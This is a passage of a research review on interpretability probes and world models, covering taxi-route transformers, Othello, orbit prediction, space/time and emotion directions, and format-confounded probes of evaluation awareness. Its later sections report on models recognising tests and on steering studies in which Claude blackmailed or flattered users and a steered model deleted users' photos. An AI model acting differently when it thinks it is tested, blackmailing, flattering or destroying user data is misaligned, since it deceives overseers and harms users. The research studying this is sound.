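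Checking whether single moves are legal is a much weaker test. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

### A map with six corners

Suppose a town has three corners on an upper street, numbered 1 to 3 from west to east, and corners 4 to 6 directly below them. Every street is one-way, running either east (E) or south (S), and every trip starts at corner 1. The routes ES and SE both end at corner 5, where the only legal continuation is E. The route S ends at corner 4, where E and EE are both legal. The table compares the true map with two faulty models. Model A always allows another move east on the lower street, while model B allows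 two moves east after any turn south.

| Continuations accepted | After ES (corner 5) | After SE (corner 5) | After S (corner 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True map | E | E | E, EE |
| Model A | E, EE, EEE, … | E, EE, EEE, … | E, EE, EEE, … |
| Model B | E, EE | E | E, EE |

A model passes the compression test if it accepts the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. Model A passes for ES and SE, even though some of the continuations it accepts are illegal. Model B fails because it accepts EE after ES but not after SE.

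The distinction test compares histories that lead to different states. EE is the shortest continuation that is legal from corner 4 but not from corner 5. Recall is the share of such true differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. Model A has a recall of 0 because it accepts EE at both corners. Model B reproduces this difference if the driver reached corner 5 by SE, but not if the driver reached it by ES. Both models correctly allow only E as the next move after all three routes, so a test of single moves at these corners would not detect either fault.

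A language model gives every move some probability, so Vafa and colleagues counted a move as accepted if its probability was above 1%. To test compression, they took a pair of histories and sampled 30 complete continuations after one of them. The pair failed if any move in any continuation was not accepted after the other history.

### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes between Manhattan's 4,580 intersections. Each training example gave the start, the destination and the directions in between. The first dataset contained 2.9 million shortest paths between the endpoints of real taxi rides. The second had 31 million "noisy" shortest paths, for which the researchers randomly lengthened streets to imitate traffic. The third had 91 million random walks. A linear probe decoded the current intersection from the transformers' last layer.

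| Training routes | Top next move legal | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| None (untrained) | 3% | 10% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of start and destination, but it passed the compression test only 10% of the time. The random-walk model told different states apart almost perfectly, yet it failed half of the compression tests. It passed all of them when the continuations were a single move long, so its inconsistency appeared only with longer continuations.

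The shortest-path models fail partly because of how the tests compare them with the street map. Many legal turns never lie on a shortest path to the destination, so a model that predicts its training data well should give them almost no probability. The tests count this as a failure to recover the map. That is a fair way to test whether the model learned the map, but it doesn't show that the model learned its training data badly. Random walks include inefficient turns and reach the same corner by many routes, so training on them favors learning the whole map more than training on shortest paths does.

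The researchers had the models generate routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections, then drew the streets these routes would require. Their algorithm added a false street only where a route made an illegal turn. Even the random-walk model's map had streets labelled northwest that headed east, and others that would need flyovers. When the researchers instead put random errors into correct routes, at the model's own error rate, the map stayed much closer to Manhattan, so the model's errors don't resemble random mistakes. But the map was drawn from the model's routes, not from anything inside the network, and a driver with a perfect map who mistook one corner for another could also take turns that fit no real street.

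Vafa and colleagues tested the models with detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's move with the legal move it had ranked lowest. With detours at 1% of steps, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path model fell from 99% to 66%, and at 10% of steps it fell to 6%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 93% of the time with detours at half of all steps, and 51% of the time at three quarters.

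### Othello and seating puzzles

Training data mattered just as much in Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested Li and colleagues' two original networks. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on distinction recall, while the random-game network scored 0.98 and 1.00. When a random legal move replaced the network's choice 10% of the time, the championship network completed 5% of games without an illegal move, compared with 97% for the random-game network. The nonlinear board probes had shown a much smaller gap between the two networks, less than eight percentage points.

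The near-perfect compression score is probably weak evidence about the endgame. The researchers took pairs of histories from boards that at least two of 1,000 random games had reached, and random games seldom reach the same board after the first few moves. So the score is compatible with the rise in illegal moves that Cao and colleagues found late in the game.

The third domain was a puzzle about which of three people sits in which seat. A state is the set of arrangements that the statements so far still allow. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements fixed the whole arrangement, but it scored only 0.21 on compression, often accepting a new statement after one set of statements and rejecting it after another set that allowed the same arrangements. The best of the eight language models, Qwen 1.5 110B, scored 0.53. These models date from 2024 or earlier. The experiment used no probes, so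 it adds little to the comparison between decoding and coherence.

### Where the taxi model goes wrong

Even a very low error rate can produce a low compression score. If the 30 continuations averaged 50 moves each, they would contain 1,500 moves, and independent errors at a rate of about one in 2,200 moves would make half of all pairs fail. The score also depends on the threshold. When Vafa and colleagues lowered it from 1% to 0.01%, the random-walk model's compression score rose from about 0.5 to 0.79, while distinction precision stayed at 1.00 and recall fell only to 0.97. No threshold gave perfect scores, as they stress, but at 0.01% the model looks much closer to coherent than the headline figure suggests.

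Longer training also helps. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained on the random walks for six passes instead of one, because performance had not levelled off after the first. An ordinary transformer then scored 0.65 on compression. With random detours at three quarters of steps, 85% of its routes were valid, compared with 74% in the original study. Training the network to predict its own next activation as well as the next move raised the compression score to 0.71 and the share of valid routes to 95%.

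*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) gives the most detailed reply, based on the internal activations of the random-walk model. The researchers computed a difference-of-means direction for each intersection and could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the model uses these directions, they chose pairs of intersections that were each one move from the same destination but required different moves to reach it. They then subtracted the direction for the taxi's real intersection from the activations and added the direction for the other one. In 93% of 200 cases, the model chose the move that would be right from the other intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so in only 8% of cases when they used a random intersection's direction.

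They also found evidence that the model represents the streets. After they added an intersection's direction and gave the model a move, the direction for the correct next intersection grew the most for 76.6% of streets. Another part of the activation encodes which way the destination lies. Removing it left the moves legal but made distant destinations hard to reach.

Beckmann and colleagues conclude that the model's map is accurate but that the model sometimes loses track of its current position. The directions for thousands of intersections overlap because they share a small part of activation space. When the signal for the current position is weak, a wrong intersection can become the most active one. This is often harmless, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. The signal drops sharply when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least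 20 from its destination. Such states make up 0.1% of all states in ordinary rides but 5.4% in rides between random pairs of intersections, like those used to reconstruct the map. Repeated detours also produce such states.

To test this explanation, they added the correct intersection's direction after every move:

| Measure | Without the addition | With the addition |
|---|---|---|
| Rides with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
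| Successful rides with detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

The addition prevented about two thirds of the illegal rides, which is strong evidence that many of the model's errors occur because it loses track of its position. But it removed only about a third of the shortfall in compression and a quarter of the failures with detours. The addition may be too crude to restore the position fully, or other faults may contribute.

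They could decode the correct shared intersection at the end of both histories in all 146 pairs they inspected, yet 94 of the pairs failed the compression test. When they kept the histories fixed and moved the destination farther away, lengthening the continuations, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. The errors therefore arise later in the ride, not because the model places the two taxis at different intersections when the continuations begin. Still, the two runs in a pair differ only in their histories, so something left over from those histories must affect the later moves. The compression test correctly detected that the model's behaviour depends on more than the state.

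A probe can succeed on a model that behaves incoherently because it shows that the position is present in the activations at the points tested, while the compression test requires the model to use the position consistently through every sampled continuation. A probe's average accuracy also depends mostly on common states, whereas Vafa and colleagues sampled states uniformly, so rare states counted as much as common ones. Common states matter most for explaining what the model usually does, but rare ones matter for relying on it in unfamiliar conditions.

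The reply's defense does not extend to the models trained on shortest paths. By Beckmann and colleagues' measure, only 13% of intersections in the shortest-path model and 17% in the noisy one reach 90% decoding accuracy. Vafa and colleagues' probe averaged 91% and 92% for models trained on the same two kinds of data. The two sets of figures come from different decoders and measure different things, but a few busy, well-decoded intersections may have raised the probe's averages enough to hide many poorly decoded ones.

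### Orbits and the law of gravity

A model might also track the state well enough for its own task but fail to use it for anything else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by training models further on small new tasks whose labels depend only on the state. They call the method an inductive bias probe, but unlike a usual probe, it changes the whole network and examines its predictions. If the model generalises from the state, it should give the same prediction for two inputs in the same state, and often different predictions for inputs in different states. These requirements extend compression and distinction to new tasks.

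An Othello experiment fine-tuned models on randomly labelled boards, using 100 examples at a time. A transformer that had learned to predict moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, no better than an untrained one at 0.71, and it was worse than the untrained one at separating different boards. It was especially likely to give two boards the same label if they had the same legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues' taxi model also groups states by legal moves, yet its individual intersections remain decodable, so such grouping does not show that the finer state is missing. The Othello transformer's training did help greatly on less arbitrary tasks. For example, it could tell which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the untrained network.

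The best-known experiment concerns planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated orbits in 10 million solar systems, and its predictions of new positions had an R² above 0.9999. Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer to predict this force and then used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. On five samples of solar systems it returned five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and none resembled Newton's. As a check, they applied the same procedure to a simple predictor that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, and recovered the correct law every time.

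The experiment shows that the transformer did not generalise to forces in line with Newton's law. It is weaker evidence that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. All five formulas came from one fine-tuned model's predictions on random selections from the same test set, so the differences between them may only show that symbolic regression is unstable when no simple formula fits.

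The comparison also favoured the simple predictor. The force on a light planet depends on the planet's mass, but its orbit hardly does, so the transformer could not have learned the mass from the orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data, so that the transformer could infer the masses' effect. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and its formula was still wrong.

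In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure to the transformer's design. The original transformer divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, so it had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. It learned this imperfectly, since a linear probe on the token vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and varied how many past positions the network had access to. With two positions, a probe decoded the force with an R² of about 0.999. With 100, the R² for the force fell to about 0.9, but the R² for the dimensions of the ellipse was about 0.998. They infer that the network with two positions computes forces, as Newton did, while the network with 100 fits ellipses, as Kepler did.

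This reply uses a successful probe to answer a failure of generalisation, but probe results are the kind of evidence in dispute. The force's horizontal and vertical components are each close to a weighted sum of three successive positions. Any network that predicts the next position from the last two might therefore make these components decodable without using a force as an intermediate step, though this would not explain why the force's overall strength was also decodable. Liu and colleagues did not intervene on the activations or repeat the fine-tuning test, either of which would be more informative.

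A network that fits ellipses would still have learned something true about orbits. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that understanding comes in degrees and that deep networks usually have it in loosely connected fragments, each reliable within a limited range. This fits the taxi model, which handles most rides well but loses track of its location on long, unusual ones. However, calling a world model partial is informative only if researchers also specify where it works, which they can't learn from a probe tested on ordinary data.

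## Does decoding places, dates and emotions show more than word associations?

Unlike the taxi models, which learned Manhattan from routes, a large language model has to learn geography from ordinary text. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a literal map of the world in Llama-2's activations. They compiled six sets of names with known locations or dates, ran each name through the network and stored the activation at its last token. They used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, to predict the coordinates or date from the activation. The table gives R² on names absent from the probes' training data.

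| Dataset | Names | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures, year of death | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books, release date | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines, publication date | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

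Probes with a hidden layer scored at most 0.02 higher than linear probes. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models learn more than "superficial statistics" and have the "basic ingredients of a world model", but they add that coordinates alone don't amount to a causal model of the world.

Gurnee and Tegmark also saw that a probe could produce this map even if the network didn't have one. If the network had a separate feature for each country, the probe could weight the feature for France by France's latitude, and do the same for every other country, which would put each place at the centre of its country. The probe would then have learned the geography from its labels. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the training data. They scored each prediction by the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to the true location than that prediction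 was, so 0.5 is chance. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out. The probes put missing countries in roughly the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the network has a map, because it could also have features for larger regions.

They then looked for single neurons whose weights align with a probe's direction. Fixing one "time neuron" in Llama-2-7B at different values changed the decade in which the model placed a song, a film and a book, so the model does use that neuron. Switching off a "space neuron" worsened the model's predictions most when the next word was one like "Europe", for example in a sentence about Mount Etna. The model therefore uses this neuron too, but a neuron that marks which continent a place is in would have the same effect as one that is part of a map.

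### A map from word counts

Word associations offer a simpler explanation for the probes' success. Places in one country share a language, a currency and neighbours, and people from one century share events and vocabulary, so their names occur near similar words. A model that gives similar vectors to names found near similar words will place neighbours and contemporaries close together, whether or not it represents where the places are or when the people lived.

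This idea predates large language models. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) traces it to J. R. Firth's 1957 remark that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". In 2009, Louwerse and Zwaan recovered the relative positions of cities from word co-occurrences. In 2021, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard found that BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 predicted city coordinates no better than static word embeddings. Gurnee and Tegmark objected that this work covered only a few hundred cities and small models, but they didn't try static embeddings on their own much larger datasets.

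Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why word counts produce such regular maps. Static embeddings depend on how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict, which is approximately

M_ij = log[P_ij / (P_i P_j)],

where P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and P_i and P_j are their separate frequencies. The embeddings keep the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues. The key assumption is that M_ij depends only on how far apart two things are in time or space.

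The four seasons make a small example. Let M be a for a season with itself, b for neighbouring seasons and c for opposite ones. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the rows of M are

(a, b, c, b), (b, a, b, c), (c, b, a, b), (b, c, b, a).

The vectors (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) are eigenvectors with eigenvalue a − c. Using them as coordinates puts winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), so the seasons lie in order around a circle. Of the other two eigenvectors, one has the same value for every season, and the other, (1, −1, 1, −1), has eigenvalue a − 2b + c. This is smaller than a − c whenever neighbouring seasons occur together more often than opposite ones.

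The same reasoning predicts a circle for months, an open curve for historical years and smooth waves across a map for the American states. Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of language models. A linear probe can recover a date or a coordinate by adding up the waves. The slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues, so the first few components give a blurred map and later ones sharpen it. The circle of months remained even when the researchers deleted all co-occurrences between months, because many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are also associated with particular times of year.

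The theory makes the contrast between word statistics and the world less sharp. Word counts have a map-like structure because places have locations, so even static embeddings contain real geographic information. But this means that a map-like arrangement is no evidence that a network has done more than record which words occur together. The proofs cover only static embeddings, and Karkada and colleagues do not yet have a theory of how a language model uses context, for instance to recognise that "May" is a month.

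Researchers still often read such arrangements as evidence of more than word associations. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) rank texts along a line from early examples to late ones and treat the resulting order as evidence of structured real-world information. For news articles, they compare this line with one drawn between random examples. That comparison rules out a chance result, but the order could still come from changes in news vocabulary.

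### The same probes on static vectors

Barenholtz ran the missing comparison on two of the original datasets, the worldwide places and the historical figures. He kept the original split and type of probe but replaced each activation with the average of the static vectors for the words in the name. R² was 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, depending on the embedding. When he repeated the original analysis, probes on Llama-2-7B's activations reached 0.87 for coordinates and 0.78 for year of death.

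To see what these vectors reflect, he looked for words whose similarity to a place name varies with the place's position. Names of places further east are more similar to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of places further west are more similar to the names of American universities such as Purdue. Similarity to a single word correlated with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45, although none of these words states a coordinate.

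Averaged word vectors can't distinguish two places or people with the same name. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has one fixed vector for each Wikipedia article. The table covers only names with such a vector, and these names are easier for every method. Pythia-2.8B is a smaller language model than Llama-2-7B.

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
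|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors match Pythia's R² for places, and their R² for years of death is statistically indistinguishable from Llama's. But for a typical place, Pythia's error is half that of the article vectors. This difference doesn't show up in R² because R² squares the errors, which gives a few very bad guesses a lot of weight.

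The article vectors also have unfair advantages. Each one already belongs to a specific person or place, whereas a language model has to infer which one a name refers to. The vectors come from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the datasets, and their training uses the links between articles, which probably follow geography more closely than ordinary sentences do. Barenholtz therefore presents them as an existence proof rather than an equal competitor. They show that fixed associations can be enough to achieve most of the score once it is clear what a name refers to.

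Llama's advantage over averaged word vectors comes from processing the name in the layers after the input embeddings. Averaging the input embeddings over the name's tokens gave an R² of only 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about the same as the word vectors.

### Countries, centuries and finer positions

Barenholtz scored a predictor that is given each place's true country and guesses that country's average position. Its R² was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. A predictor given a person's century scored almost 1.00 on year of death. An R² of 0.9 therefore doesn't show whether a model represents a map or only which country each place is in.

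To measure how well the predictions ordered places within a country, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predicted and true positions, then correlated the remainders. For Llama the correlation was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. The same calculation for dates within centuries gave at most 0.14 for any representation, as expected when even Llama's typical error is 84 years. Barenholtz takes these results to mean that the language models' advantage lies mostly in sorting names into the right country or century, which richer word associations could also explain.

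One of his controls suggests that Llama's activations contain more than this. He removed everything that a linear map could predict from a place's country and trained a new probe on the remainder. Its correlations within countries were higher than the original probe's, at 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The original probe's weak ordering was therefore presumably due more to its training than to what the activations contain, since differences between countries account for most of the error that training reduces. When he also removed what the static vectors could predict beyond the country, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39, while removing random directions of the same total variance left them at 0.54 and 0.52. Most of the finer ordering therefore goes beyond what averaged word vectors can linearly predict. It could still come from associations too rich for one averaged vector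 to capture, or partly from the spelling of place names.

In the hardest test, Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probes' training data, and every probe did worse than guessing the average position. Llama's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. On unseen periods of history, Llama's R² was 0.19 and Pythia's was 0.11, while all the static vectors scored below zero.

The failure on continents is weak evidence against a map. A probe trained without the Americas has to predict longitudes far outside its training range, and Llama's median longitude error there was about 150 degrees. If the network's internal coordinates differ from latitude and longitude, as Gurnee and Tegmark suggest, a probe needs examples from all over the world to learn the conversion. Success on countries left out of training isn't decisive evidence for a map either, because those countries share vocabulary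 with neighbours in the training data. Barenholtz proposes a better test, which is to describe a place as being somewhere that its name and usual associations don't suggest.

### Emotions without emotion words

Barenholtz applied the same comparison to claims about internal states. By Barenholtz's account, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average for the other emotions. These directions predicted what characters feel in other texts. They told the model not to use the emotion's name or any direct synonym, so that the directions would reflect concepts and not words.

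Banning the emotion word leaves the vocabulary that usually surrounds it. In Sofroniew and colleagues' example for "desperate", a man has lost his job, his wife has left him and he faces arrest. Words for unemployment, separation and arrest often appear near "desperate" in other texts, so a probe can decode the emotion from static word vectors.

The original stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories covering 12 emotions, which another researcher had generated with the same prompt and a small Qwen model. On new topics, averaged word vectors separated each emotion from the others with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. Classifying stories with these vectors gave the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Even directions built from the static vectors of words such as "grief", without any stories, gave the right emotion 28% to 33% of the time.

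Stories written to avoid an emotion word might contain unusually obvious clues instead, so Barenholtz also tested Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions. Deleting every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the average AUROC by only about 0.01, to between 0.78 and 0.81. These results show that banning emotion words can't rule out a lexical explanation, but not how much of Claude's performance it would account for, since the stories and the number of emotions were different. Sofroniew and colleagues also used scenarios in which one quantity changes while the wording stays nearly constant, and averaged word vectors can't be usefully tested on those.

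### A direction for pain

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a direction specific to pain in 25 open models. They wrote 200 sentences, half about physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain and half about other things, including fear and harmless bodily sensations. One pain sentence was "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:". On unseen sentences, the difference-of-means direction separated the pain sentences from the others with an AUROC of 0.91 to 1.00. Barenholtz got 0.85 to 0.88 with static vectors, while the best keyword classifier had reached 0.73.

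The direction's low similarity to directions for fear and negative emotion, which was the original evidence that it is specific to pain, depends partly on the choice of controls. The controls included sentences about fear and negative emotion, so subtracting their average removed much of what these states share with pain. When Tagliabue and colleagues subtracted neutral sentences instead, the average cosine similarity rose from 0.12 to 0.58 with fear and from 0.21 to 0.77 with negative emotion. Static vectors show almost the same pattern. However, the models' directions separated pain from intense positive experiences in every model, while static vectors did so with an AUROC of only 0.66 to 0.71.

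In the latest version of their paper, Tagliabue and colleagues add their own tests with static vectors. They confirm that the vectors separate pain sentences from controls, but the vectors do not reproduce other findings. Across 420 short conversations, the models' pain score was 1.03 standard deviations higher when a user mistreated the model than when the user was suffering. The difference ranged from −0.44 to 0.30 for four sets of static vectors. In another test, the researchers redirected the user's insults, changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot", and the models' pain scores fell clearly although the wording hardly changed.

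These tests are much better evidence than the sentence classification, because an average of word vectors contains little information about who is insulting whom. But the tests don't establish that the direction represents the model's own pain. Conversations in which a user described a broken arm or a kidney stone scored lowest of all 21 types, below factual questions. Tagliabue and colleagues measured the activations just before the model replies, and they accept that the direction may track the state of whoever speaks next.

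### Effects on behaviour

Static vectors can't explain what happens when researchers change a model's activations, and Barenholtz excludes such experiments from his argument. He reports that Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion representations affected how often Claude resorted to blackmail or flattered users. When Tagliabue and colleagues added the pain direction to 25 models as they continued neutral sentences, all of them began to express distress and worthlessness. They also had a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B choose between two buttons, one of which deleted the user's photos. The table shows how often it chose that button with each added direction.

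| What the other button did | Pain | Sadness | Fear | Random direction | No steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 59% | 3% | 13% | 0% |
| Turned on a lamp | 83% | 10% | 7% | 8% | 0% |

The direction clearly affects the model's choices, and its effect is more specific than a random direction's. But the effect doesn't look much like pain. The model pressed a free button labelled as relieving its pain 56% of the time with steering and 86% without. When asked which button would be better to press and which would be worse, it named the harmful button as both on 52% of prompts. In 140 conversations where users insulted or dismissed the model, it never chose the harmful button unless the researchers added the direction. The steering results therefore don't show that the direction has this effect in ordinary use.

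Emotion directions may also act partly through word choice. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that steering a model along emotional dimensions changes how often it refuses requests. They propose that words typical of refusing and of complying have different emotional associations, so steering makes one group more likely than the other. Freezing the scores of those words while the model wrote its answer greatly reduced refusals. But steering still had an effect with the scores frozen, and the researchers don't claim that word choice is the only mechanism.

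The same explanation could account for much of the distress in the pain experiment, since the pain direction directly raises the probability of words such as "hurt" and "worthless". It fits the button choices less well, because the model answered with arbitrary names such as "violet" or "guitar". The steered model may instead favour whichever button has the more distressing description, which would explain why it gave the same answer to opposite questions.

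## How much of a probe's score do the wording and format of the input explain?

Static word vectors come from large amounts of text, but much cruder descriptions of an input can also predict the property a probe is meant to detect. Examples include whether the input is a multiple-choice question and which sequences of letters it contains.

Format is a particular problem for probes of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers want to detect this because tests are misleading if a model behaves well only during them. The usual probe separates benchmark questions from messages that people sent to a chatbot. But benchmark questions, unlike chat messages, mostly follow rigid templates, so the probe could succeed by detecting the template.

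In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separately varied the context and format of prompts to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe was trained on 1,076 benchmark questions and an equal number of chat messages of similar length. In two further sets, context and format did not match. One contained chat messages that a language model had rewritten as benchmark questions, and the other contained opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about dialogues. A second probe was trained on all four sets. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests at layer 24.

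| Prompts | Context | Format | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from MuTual | Test | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat messages | Ordinary use | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten chat messages | Ordinary use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe classifies inputs by format in every row. It responds to the template rather than to formal language, since it still classified chat messages as ordinary use when they were rewritten in an academic tone without a template.

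Devbunova concludes that a probe can learn the context once format no longer predicts the label. The last column is weak support for this, because the test prompts came from the same four sources as the training prompts. A probe could have learned to recognise each source, for example by the style of the model that did the rewriting. The opening line of a dialogue alone also gives little sign that it belongs to a test.

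It is debatable whether the 94.5% is an error. A model has no direct access to a prompt's origin, and a question with four lettered options looks like a test even if it began as a chat message, so the model may infer from the format that it is in a test. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a test. With a system prompt that reminded it of this role, it added the sign to 99.7% of answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, but to only 5.0% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. When the prompt also said that the conversation was an evaluation, the HarmBench figure rose to 94.3%. The sign therefore depends on more than format, though format seems to be a strong cue when the prompt doesn't state the context. The training may have strengthened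 this cue, because the examples with the sign came from benchmarks and those without it came from real chats.

Donnelly and colleagues then used the sign to label individual answers and tested ten linear probes against those labels. None predicted the sign reliably. However, they had fitted the probes to the original Qwen model, and the extra training may have changed the activations enough to cause some of the failures.

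### Probes built from matched prompts

Another way to keep a probe from learning format is to train it on pairs of prompts with the same format. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs matched in style, length and topic. One prompt in a pair might say "You are talking to a real user" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The probe's direction was the average difference in activations between the two prompts. They tested it in six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, on prompts from the honesty test MASK and messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 in every model, while random directions stayed near 0.5.

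The matching applies only to the prompts that produced the direction. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that MASK and WildChat still differ in topic, style and length. A direction built from mentions of evaluators could separate the two sets because it overlaps with a direction for scripted or formal text. In one model, Nemotron, the direction also reversed between benchmarks when the probe averaged over all the tokens in a prompt, which is hard to reconcile with a general signal of being in a test. The probe's AUROC was about 0.3 on MASK, and the direction had the opposite orientation on the two benchmarks that set the probe's threshold.

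The two experiments suggest that a probe trained on benchmark questions and chat messages learns format, and that a direction that didn't come from format still separates some test prompts from chats, though much less well. Neither shows that a model recognises tests independently of format. Applying the matched-pair direction to Devbunova's four sets would be a better test, because it would remove the format confounder from the test data as well as the training data.

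Researchers who use matched pairs must also choose their wording, and this choice can change the result. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of announcing ordinary use, and put each of the 36 combinations around identical task text. Probe directions from the same combination but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. The similarity between directions from different combinations averaged only 0.37. On four Qwen2.5 models, the probe's score rose with model size for 21 combinations and fell for 15, with correlations from −0.99 to 0.94, so a researcher who used only one combination could have reported either trend. Four models are few for a correlation, but the slopes were similar when Noël recalculated them on separate halves of the test prompts.

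Those test prompts also had a format problem. They came from a common set of 400 in which the "testing" examples are multiple-choice questions and the "deployment" examples are real requests. A classifier using only word counts separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports probe AUROCs of up to 0.86 on this set across 35 models and interprets them as reflecting a salient feature of the models' representations. Because word counts alone can separate the groups, those probe scores are weak evidence of anything beyond format. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because the word-count classifier was trained on labelled examples from the same set.

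Noël also rebuilt a published probe after randomly swapping which prompt in each pair was labeled as the test. The resulting directions carried no information about testing, yet their scores, measured as distance from an AUROC of 0.5, were 70% to 116% of the published ones. He concludes that the measure is unreliable, but doesn't conclude that models fail to represent tests. The published correlation between score and model size across 15 models fell only from 0.60 to 0.56 after the correction he could apply to it.

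### Types of reasoning or sources of questions

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used 250 problems from each of three datasets. LogiQA 2.0 represented deduction (applying rules), ARC-Challenge represented induction (generalising from patterns) and αNLI represented abduction (choosing the best explanation). At layer 32 of Qwen3-14B, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But each type came from only one dataset, so a probe trained to identify the dataset would be the same probe with different class names.

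The problems contained plenty of cues to which dataset they came from. αNLI, the abductive dataset, offers two answers per problem and the other two datasets offer four. A classifier given only this number could therefore identify every abductive problem and guess between the other two types, and would be right about 67% of the time. Sahoo and colleagues report only 33.3% for such a classifier, which seems too low. Their probe also separated the two datasets with four options almost perfectly, so it must have had other cues, such as vocabulary or subject.

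To remove the format, they fitted a regression that predicts each activation h from the source dataset, the number of options and the length of the model's answer. They then trained a new probe on what the regression couldn't predict,

r = h − ĥ(source, options, length).

Its accuracy was about 33.5%, where guessing gives 33.3%. They conclude that format accounted for all of the original separation.

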